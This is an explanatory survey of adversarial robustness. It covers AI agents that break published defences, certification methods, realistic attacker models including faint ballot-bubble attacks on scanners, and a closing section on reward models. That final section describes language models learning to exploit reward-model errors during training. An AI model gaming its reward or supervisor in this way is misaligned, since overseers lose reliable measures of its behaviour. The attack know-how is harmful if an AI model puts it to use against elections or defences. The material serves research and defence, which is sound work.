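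### AI agents that break defences

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can carry out these attacks. Its team began with 612,495 research papers and narrowed these to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run, even after a few hours' work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 simplified defences from a course that teaches people to attack such defences.

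An agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return altered versions of the images within that budget. The agent succeeds if the defended model's accuracy on the altered images is less than half of its clean accuracy. Even a perfect attacker might not score 100%, because the benchmark includes some adversarially trained models, and the best of these keep well over half of their accuracy under attack.

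General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that works in four stages. With the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, these are the numbers of the 51 real defences that passed each stage:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the whole defence | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
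| Make an attack with many steps work | 11 |

Most failures came before the attack itself. Many defences alter the image with code that is hard to convert into a form the agent can use. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixels, which was useless for finding errors. The agents broke none of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because they kept calling functions that version lacked.

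The final version of the benchmark, which Carlini and colleagues published in July 2025, added newer models:

| Attacker | Simplified defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

On its own, Claude Opus 4 broke more than twice the share of real defences that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but about the same share of simplified ones. Breaking a defence in the benchmark does not always refute the original paper, because the benchmark team may have used a simplified version of the defence or poor settings. AI agents have become much more capable since July 2025, so they can probably break more defences now than they did in these tests.

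Developers could probably afford to run such an agent on their own defences before publishing them, since an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first version of the benchmark. Agents can also invent attacks. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly modified and tested existing attacks on language models, and produced new ones that outperformed more than 30 published methods.

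## Can resistance to small perturbations be proved?

Researchers can prove resistance for some networks and some images, usually with a large loss of accuracy. A failed attack does not prove that a network is resistant. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after projected gradient descent with 200 steps and ten restarts, at a budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that made the network classify the image as a 2.

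### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof, for one model f, one input x, one norm and one budget ε, that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

A certificate applies to a single image and a maximum perturbation size, so a proof at 2/255 does not cover perturbations of 3/255. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking*, it also guarantees only that the model's answer is stable. If the model labels a dog as a cat, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every image within that size of perturbation. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that the model classifies correctly and for which a proof exists. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

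Such proofs are possible because the set of permitted images has an exact definition. An L-infinity budget keeps each value between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, whereas nobody has a formula for "all images that a person would still call a dog". The network is also a known sequence of arithmetic operations on those values. At ε = 8/255, a CIFAR-10 picture has far too many permitted versions to test one by one, so a proof has to cover all of them together.

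### Exact verification

Many networks use ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If no perturbation within the budget changes the sign of any ReLU's input, the network is linear over that range, and standard methods can find the exact worst case. If a ReLU's input can have either sign, an exact verifier may have to examine both possibilities. With 30 such ReLUs, there are up to 2^30 combinations, or more than a billion.

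*Reluplex* (2017) reduced this work by extending the simplex algorithm, a classic method for linear problems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the search lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency along the way, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when it has to. The 2017 paper tested the method on the networks of ACAS Xu, a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions.

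The same team proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is always fast. Many individual images are still easy to verify. Modern verifiers compute quick approximate bounds first and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. Eight teams entered such tools in the field's annual contest in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

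### Interval bounds

A cheaper method replaces every number in the network with a range. Take the earlier image (0.5, 0.3, 0.4) and a budget of 0.05, so that the values lie between 0.45 and 0.55, 0.25 and 0.35, and 0.35 and 0.45. Suppose one layer computes the scores of two classes:

A = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃
B = x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃

On the original image, A is 0.5 and B is 0.3, so the answer is A. The lowest possible A comes from taking the low end of the range for each value with a positive weight and the high end for each value with a negative weight, which gives 2 × 0.45 − 3 × 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.2. The same method gives a highest A of 0.8 and a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for B. If a ReLU follows the layer, it applies to both ends of the range, so −0.1 to 1.1 would become 0 to 1.1.

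No permitted image produces a wrong answer, but these ranges overlap, so they cannot prove it. The lowest A needs x₁ = 0.45 and the highest B needs x₁ = 0.55, so they cannot occur in the same image. The difference A − B equals x₁ − x₂, which stays between 0.1 and 0.3. Interval bounds do not capture this because they are computed for each score separately. Gowal and colleagues avoid the problem in the last layer by subtracting the formulas before computing the range. ReLUs prevent the same shortcut in earlier layers, and the ranges become looser as the network gets deeper.

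The calculation takes about as long as two forward passes, so developers can use it throughout training. The loss uses the worst case, in which the correct class gets the low end of its range and every other class gets the high end. Gowal and colleagues started with a budget of zero and raised it slowly, because training was otherwise unstable. Training adjusted their networks until the crude bounds became fairly tight.

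Looser bounds usually train better networks than more precise ones. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, cite evidence that more precise bounds make the loss harder to optimise. Their method, AD-CERT, combines the interval loss with a term that pulls the network's probabilities on attacked images towards those of an adversarially trained network on the clean versions.

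### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do not analyse the network's layers at all. They build a new classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to 100 copies of the image, and note the network's most common answer, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get the answer A.
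3. From that count, calculate p, a lower bound on the probability of A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, return A with a certified L2 radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and 90.3% of the 100,000 copies get the answer A, which makes p about 90%. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

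The formula follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud around the image. The classifier gets up to 10% of the cloud wrong, and an attacker who changes the image by δ moves the whole cloud by δ. The move does the most damage if all the misclassified points lie in the direction of δ, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to it. The noise is normally distributed in that direction, so a boundary that cuts off 10% of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.64, from the centre. A move of 0.3 raises the share of wrong answers to about 25%, and a move of 0.64 raises it to 50%, a tie. Any other arrangement of the errors is less harmful, so a change shorter than 0.64 cannot alter the majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot justify a larger radius.

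The method works with any network, though developers normally train the network on noisy images first. Its certificate applies to the majority vote, not to the network's answer on a single image. The guarantee is also statistical, so at 99.9% confidence, a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten false certificates.

Converting the result to L-infinity makes it much weaker. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so an L2 radius of 0.64 guarantees an L-infinity radius of only 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255. For a standard ImageNet picture, the same L2 radius guarantees only 0.4/255, less than one brightness step. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 requires an L2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, p must be 99.97% to reach that radius, which requires about 27,000 noisy copies that all get the same answer.

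Other kinds of noise do not solve this. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that, for a wide class of noise distributions, the L-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. Gaussian noise already achieves that rate. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) showed that the noise must grow with √d to keep the same radius. ImageNet pictures have 49 times as many values as CIFAR-10 pictures, so they need seven times as much noise.

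The limit is less severe if the larger image shows the same scene in more detail. Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images remain recognisable under stronger noise. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels reduces independent noise sevenfold, which offsets noise that is seven times stronger but also removes the extra detail. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) suggests getting around the limit by collecting more information about the network than p.

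### Networks with a built-in limit

Developers can also design a network to limit how much its scores change when its input changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the constant is 1 and the top score leads the next by m, no input change with an L2 length below m/√2 can alter the answer. The margin is divided by √2 because an attacker can lower the top score while raising another.

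Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a perturbation with an L2 size of about 0.07 was enough to erase it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave the correct class a lead of only 0.34, yet had a certified radius of 0.24. To build such a network, designers use layers that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations. Computing the certificate takes a single forward pass and involves no randomness. Attention, the central operation in transformers, has no such limit on how much it can increase distances, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

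### Certified and measured accuracy

Melis and colleagues trained the same seven-layer design with adversarial training and with AD-CERT. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Test and L-infinity budget | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
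| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

"About 0%" means that the verifier proved robustness for none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. Ten images are too few for a precise figure, so the true share could be as high as a quarter. Failure to find a proof in the time allowed also does not show that these networks are fragile. For the AD-CERT network at 8/255, the bounds from attack and proof are close, and true robust accuracy must lie between 35.84% and 36.69%.

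The gap between the best models of each kind is much larger. In the comparison by Melis and colleagues, the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, from SortNet, a specialised Lipschitz network. The most robust model in Bunzel's comparison scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget. The adversarially trained seven-layer network reaches only 41.99% under attack, so most of the gap comes from the greater size of Bunzel's top model and its 300 million generated training images, rather than directly from loose proofs. Proof methods are partly responsible for the difference in size, however, because their bounds loosen with every layer.

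Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Gowal and colleagues certified 32.04% in 2018, less than four points below AD-CERT. Recent gains are often too small to interpret. AD-CERT beats earlier ReLU methods on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet by an average of 0.37 points, while *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that changing the random seed used in training shifts certified robustness by more than most published improvements do.

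For L2 perturbations, *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) certified 81.7% of CIFAR-10 images at a budget of 36/255 and 55.8% at 108/255, or about 0.42. Bunzel's best L2 model keeps 87.28% accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 0.5. Its accuracy at 0.42 cannot be lower, so the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is at least 31 points at that budget. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports 44.3% certified accuracy with smoothing at a radius of 0.75.

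### What a proof costs

At 8/255, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is almost 20 points below that of adversarial training, which already lowers clean accuracy. Smoothing lets the developer choose how much clean accuracy to give up by setting the noise level σ. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers had a clean accuracy of 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1, but large radii could be certified only with the stronger noise.

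Smoothing also takes a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, the full validation set of 50,000 would have taken about two months, and the team certified 500. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

LipNeXt doesn't need that extra computation at prediction time, but it is less accurate. At an L2 radius of 1 on ImageNet, its two-billion-parameter version has a certified accuracy of 22.4% and a clean accuracy of 41.0%. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues reported a certified accuracy of 37% and a clean accuracy of 57% with a much smaller network, although their figures come from only 500 images and hold with high probability, not certainty.

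### Changes outside the certificate

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may give users a false sense of security. A deployed model has only the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered, and an altered image can also have a certificate. They add that certificates can help attackers by giving a distance from an image within which they need not search.

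As the objection says, a certificate cannot show whether an attack took place, but it can rule out some successful attacks. If the received image has a certified radius of 0.64, the original gets the same answer if it lies within that distance. An attacker therefore cannot have changed the answer with a perturbation of 0.64 or less, though a perturbation of 0.7 could have changed it.

Larger changes are easy to make without hiding the object. The one-pixel shift of an edge described earlier has an L2 length of 9.8, about 15 times that radius. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates for standard norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. A larger norm budget would not solve this in general, because the certificate could then cover images whose correct label has changed.

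Researchers can certify a different set of changes if they can define it exactly. Brau and colleagues describe a method for text that guarantees a model will give the same answer after a limited number of edits.

Any such guarantee also depends on the software that computes it. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler's team found exploitable faults in the published code for GloRo, a Lipschitz method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. A common way of estimating the Lipschitz constant can also lead to false guarantees, because it approaches the true value from below. If the constant is 1 and the program stops at 0.8, every certified radius is 25% too large.

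## Does resistance to small perturbations make systems safer in practice?

Robust accuracy and certificates both describe how a model handles input changes within a set limit. This robustness makes a deployed system safer only if its attackers have a reason to stay within that limit. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that real attackers rarely have such a reason.

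### What real attackers can change

The argument starts from the premise that a defence improves security only if it stops something an attacker would plausibly do. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by the inputs they are free to submit:

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped to get past a copyright detector |
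| Any input that looks genuine | A disguise that gets a banned person past face-recognition cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries a particular content or function | Spam and malware |
| Any input at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Most researchers who proposed defences assumed something close to the top row. In well over fifty papers, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attack would fail if anyone could detect the change, and found none. Concealment often helps attackers by giving them deniability and more time before anyone reacts. But an attacker who cannot hide a change can usually make a visible one or start from a different input.

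"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examines the examples that defence papers use as motivation, the most common being an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. The attacker could instead knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, which takes no expertise and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down.

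Another example is a licence plate that looks normal to the police but that traffic cameras misread. People can review the photographs, and a driver who receives someone else's ticket can challenge it, so a misreading achieves little. A driver who wants to avoid tickets would do better with mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the photograph, all of which prevent a human reviewer from reading the plate.

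### Attacks that change nothing

An attacker may not need to change the input. They can submit ordinary images until the model gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Any model with a test error above zero is vulnerable to this attack, and adversarial training usually raises test error.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 6.4% of clean images, so this attack needs about 16 attempts on average. The best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%, which means about 200 attempts. (The two networks have different designs, so robust training does not explain the whole gap.)

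Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees in a section of his own. He thinks security depends less on the number of errors than on whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method can reach only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but for most undefended models, that fraction very probably includes an image the model gets wrong. He suggests choosing a model by estimating how often attackers will be present.

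Suppose an attacker alters a share p of the CIFAR-10 images, always within 8/255, and the ordinary model misclassifies all of them. On the CIFAR-10 figures, the robust model is 75.28 percentage points more accurate on the attacked images and 5.9 points less accurate on the rest, so it makes fewer errors overall if p is above 7.3%. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an accidental one, the threshold falls to about 0.8%. The calculation favours the robust model only if attackers stay within 8/255, an assumption the rest of the paper disputes.

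Goodfellow also defends research on small perturbations as basic research that may later help security, and his co-authors accept that there are good reasons to do it that are unrelated to security. They object when researchers promise security without describing a realistic attacker.

Some attackers have more reason to hide their changes than the 2018 examples suggest. A picture meant to mislead a vision-language model may also have to look harmless to people. Someone who alters a recording to prevent voice cloning still wants it to sound normal.

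### Ballots that look blank

Elections are the closest match so far to the missing example. Most American voters fill in bubbles on paper ballots, and a scanner decides which bubbles are filled. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) and *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (Kamal, Eada and colleagues, 2026) studied what could happen if a machine learning model made that decision. The attacks targeted common research models, not any manufacturer's system.

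In their scenario, the attacker compromises a company that prints ballots and adds a faint pattern to the bubble beside one candidate's name. The bubble looks empty, but the model classifies it as filled. Voters handle the ballot before the scanner does, so a visible mark could expose the attack. White-box access is realistic because, under the current voluntary federal guidelines, manufacturers should publish how their machines classify marks.

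Several of the objections above do not apply to this scenario. The attacker cannot choose a convenient starting image, because every blank bubble is supposed to look the same. The test set attack fails against three of the four models that Kamal and colleagues tested, because those three read all 5,327 unaltered blank bubbles correctly.

If the voter skips the race, the attacker's candidate gains a vote. If the voter chooses that candidate, the count doesn't change. If the voter chooses the rival, the scanner detects two marks and should return the ballot.

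To adapt an example from Mahmood and colleagues, suppose 45% of voters choose candidate B, 43% choose A and 12% skip the race. An attacker who favours A alters the bubbles on the ballots, and the model misreads one altered bubble in ten. A gains 1.2 points from the skipped races. One B voter in ten gets a warning about a double vote, and if 30% of them submit the ballot anyway, B loses 1.35 points. A wins by 44.2% to 43.65%. A robust accuracy of 90%, which would be a record on CIFAR-10, is therefore too low to protect a close race.

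Kamal and colleagues calculate how many ballots the attacker has to alter if every altered bubble works and officials discard double votes. With B ahead by a margin Δ and receiving a share p_B of all ballots, the break-even share of altered ballots is

Δ / (1 + Δ − p_B)

In the example, the break-even share is 0.02/0.57, or 3.5%. Mahmood and colleagues estimate that the average Nevada legislative race in 2020 had about 34,000 votes. In a race of that size, the attacker would need about 5% of the ballots, or 1,700, for a 95% chance of winning. These figures assume the worst case, in which double votes are discarded. If every affected voter corrected the ballot, only skipped races would help the attacker, and the break-even share would rise to about 17%.

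### What survived printing

To decide which patterns count as imperceptible, Kamal and colleagues showed printed examples to six election security experts. For each model and attack, each expert chose a strength they considered undetectable. The team then used the most common choices across all four models, which were 16/255 in L-infinity, 20 in L1 and 2 in L2.

Using a single limit for all models hides large differences between them. For CaiT, a vision transformer, none of the six experts chose more than 8/255 in L-infinity or more than 4 in L1, so the main CaiT results under those two norms come from patterns stronger than any expert had accepted. The L2 limit matches the experts' choices better, and the table shows results at that limit for 500 blank and 500 filled bubbles. The third column gives accuracy on unaltered bubbles after printing and scanning.

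| Model | Experts whose limit was 2 or higher | Unaltered, printed | Attacked, digital | Attacked, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 5 of 6 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| VGG-16 | 6 of 6 | 97.2% | 0.0% | 94.6% |
| ResNet-20 | 6 of 6 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 98.9% |
| CaiT | 4 of 6 | 99.4% | 49.8% | 50.3% |

An accuracy of 50% usually means that the model misread every blank bubble and read the filled ones correctly. The printed attack therefore fooled CaiT on nearly all blank bubbles and the linear classifier on about 90% of them. It barely affected VGG-16 and had no visible effect on ResNet-20, although the digital version had fooled both completely.

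Laser printers imitate grey with patterns of black dots, which can destroy a faint signal, and a second network cleaned up each scan before it reached the model. The attack was designed without accounting for the printing or the cleanup. An attacker who accounted for both might do better, so the ResNet-20 result does not show that the model is safe.

Ballot readers could also pass a security test that they should fail. An undefended ResNet-20 trained by Mahmood and colleagues stayed 100% accurate under Auto-PGD with the usual loss, even when the attacker could change every pixel from black to white, because the network's extreme confidence had masked its gradients. When the attack used a version of the margin loss instead, accuracy at the same perturbation limit fell to 0%.

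The election studies weaken but do not fully refute the claim that no attacker needs concealment. An altered bubble only has to pass as blank or badly printed, which is easier than being indistinguishable from the original. Six experts chose the perturbation strengths, which does not test what voters would notice. Paper ballots also allow a check that most systems lack, because people counting by hand would see the altered bubbles as blank. Mahmood and colleagues note that audits using such hand counts can reveal a wrong result, though not necessarily its cause.

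### Protection against other kinds of change

A defence against small perturbations would still be valuable if it also protected against larger or different ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the Mądry team's MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its L-infinity limit of 0.3. They kept each digit and a two-pixel margin around it unchanged, but let the other background pixels change by any amount. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

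A cruder attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and typically caused an error within six attempts. The changes to the background were so large that a norm ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits, so training with a larger perturbation budget would not solve the problem.

Resistance to attacks under one norm partly carries over to others. Huang and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks that had been trained against L-infinity attacks. Under L2 attack, these networks kept about 70% accuracy, about 17 points below the best model on the L2 benchmark. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models mainly resist the attacks used in their training, and that training against all norms at once is difficult because the attacks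 differ so much. It finds that purification generalises better, but tests of purification have often overstated its robustness.

In 2019, Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh found that improving a model's resistance to one kind of change can weaken its resistance to another. This trade-off exists between changes limited by different norms, and between norm-limited changes and spatial ones such as rotation.

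*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a pattern an attacker can reverse with a tiny change may still survive ordinary image damage, such as blur or compression. A network that learns to ignore such patterns may lose information that would still be present in the damaged image.

Robust models can also help attackers break other models. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers, and found that adversarial examples transferred better when the model used to make them was adversarially trained. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studied vision-language systems that differed only in their image encoder. With perturbations of up to 4/255, attacks made on the standard CLIP encoder had almost no effect on systems with robust encoders, but attacks made on one robust encoder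 transferred more strongly to systems with other robust encoders. Adopting a robust encoder thus protects a system well against attackers who use an ordinary encoder to make their examples, but less well against attackers who download another robust one.

### A contest with no limit on the change

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest to measure robustness without a norm, in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. Attackers could submit any image if all the human judges agreed on what it showed. The defending model could answer "bird", answer "bicycle" or abstain, and a single confident mistake would break it. To stop models from always abstaining, the rules required correct answers on at least 80% of a private set of clean images. Half the prize money would go to the first selected defence that survived for 90 days.

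Small perturbations are convenient mainly because a program can copy the original example's label. Under these rules, people had to judge each attack instead, so the organisers planned to accept at most ten per team per day.

The contest began with a warm-up round that used three fixed attacks: shifts and rotations, L-infinity changes found without gradients, and the Boundary Attack. The scores in the table come from the contest's code page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*. Each model could abstain on the 20% of images where its confidence was lowest.

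| Images | Model | Shifts and rotations | L-infinity changes | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes of MNIST digits | Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Two classes of MNIST digits | Adversarially trained with PGD | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Birds and bicycles | Ordinary network trained on ImageNet | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Birds and bicycles | TRADES entry, January 2019 | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
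| Birds and bicycles | Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Adversarial training gave no protection against shifts and rotations on digits. The ordinary network handled shifts and rotations well on photographs, and classified 99.2% of images with common corruptions correctly, but almost always failed on small perturbations. A model can therefore have either kind of robustness without the other. The perfect score in the last row is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks, because entrants knew the three attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues wanted a second phase with live attackers because they had expected some defences to work only against these three.

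That phase seems never to have started. According to a copy of the page kept by Ecosyste.ms, a software index, the organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were checking the winning entry and preparing to launch the full contest. More than five years after September 2020, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* listing still gave that month as the date of the last change to the code. A separate competition, described in *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021), used 15,000 ImageNet pictures and aimed to find more realistic ways to generate such attacks. It did not replace the open-ended test of defences that Brown and colleagues had planned.

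### Models that train or supervise other models

Adversarial examples also matter to people who work on AI safety because of how developers often train language models. They use a reward model, which scores answers roughly as human raters would, and train the language model to produce answers that score higher. This training searches for outputs that the reward model rates highly, much as an attacker searches for inputs that make a classifier fail. If the reward model overrates some bad answers, the search may find them, although nobody intended an attack.

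Gilmer and colleagues treat adversarial examples as a case of this wider problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is bad but scores higher than any good answer. A check of 100 random answers has about a 1% chance of including such an answer. But if a developer generates 10,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer will be bad 63% of the time.

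The pressure on the supervising model depends on its role. A reward model is under pressure throughout training. A model used only to inspect a finished system is under much less, though the pressure increases if developers adjust and retrain the system each time it fails inspection. Training a model to imitate human examples creates little pressure, because there is no score to exploit.

Research on small perturbations supports the concern. It shows that a model with excellent average accuracy can fail almost completely once something searches for its errors, and that developers have repeatedly judged models robust because their own searches were too weak. Better performance does not reliably solve the problem. In 2022, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a superhuman version of the Go program KataGo in 97% of games. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computation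 used to train KataGo.

The comparison has limits. A language model in training can write anything, so it resembles an unrestricted attacker more than one confined to a norm ball. A reward model that resists small changes to its input could still overrate a completely different bad answer. Training normally uses only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, so it is closer to a score-based attack with very many queries. It also has to find habits that raise the score on many prompts, just as a universal perturbation has to work on many images.

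Developers also have options that the defender of a fixed classifier lacks. They can collect new human ratings during training and use them to correct the reward model's errors. They often penalise the language model for moving too far from its original version, which works somewhat like a perturbation budget. An attacker also searches specifically for errors, while training rewards high-scoring answers, which may include good ones. How often the language model learns to exploit errors therefore has to be measured in each system and cannot be inferred from image benchmarks.

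Results on small perturbations apply most directly when the model being trained produces images or sound. An image generator trained to maximize a classifier's score could learn to add faint patterns that raise it without improving the picture. A classifier that is robust to small changes would make that harder.
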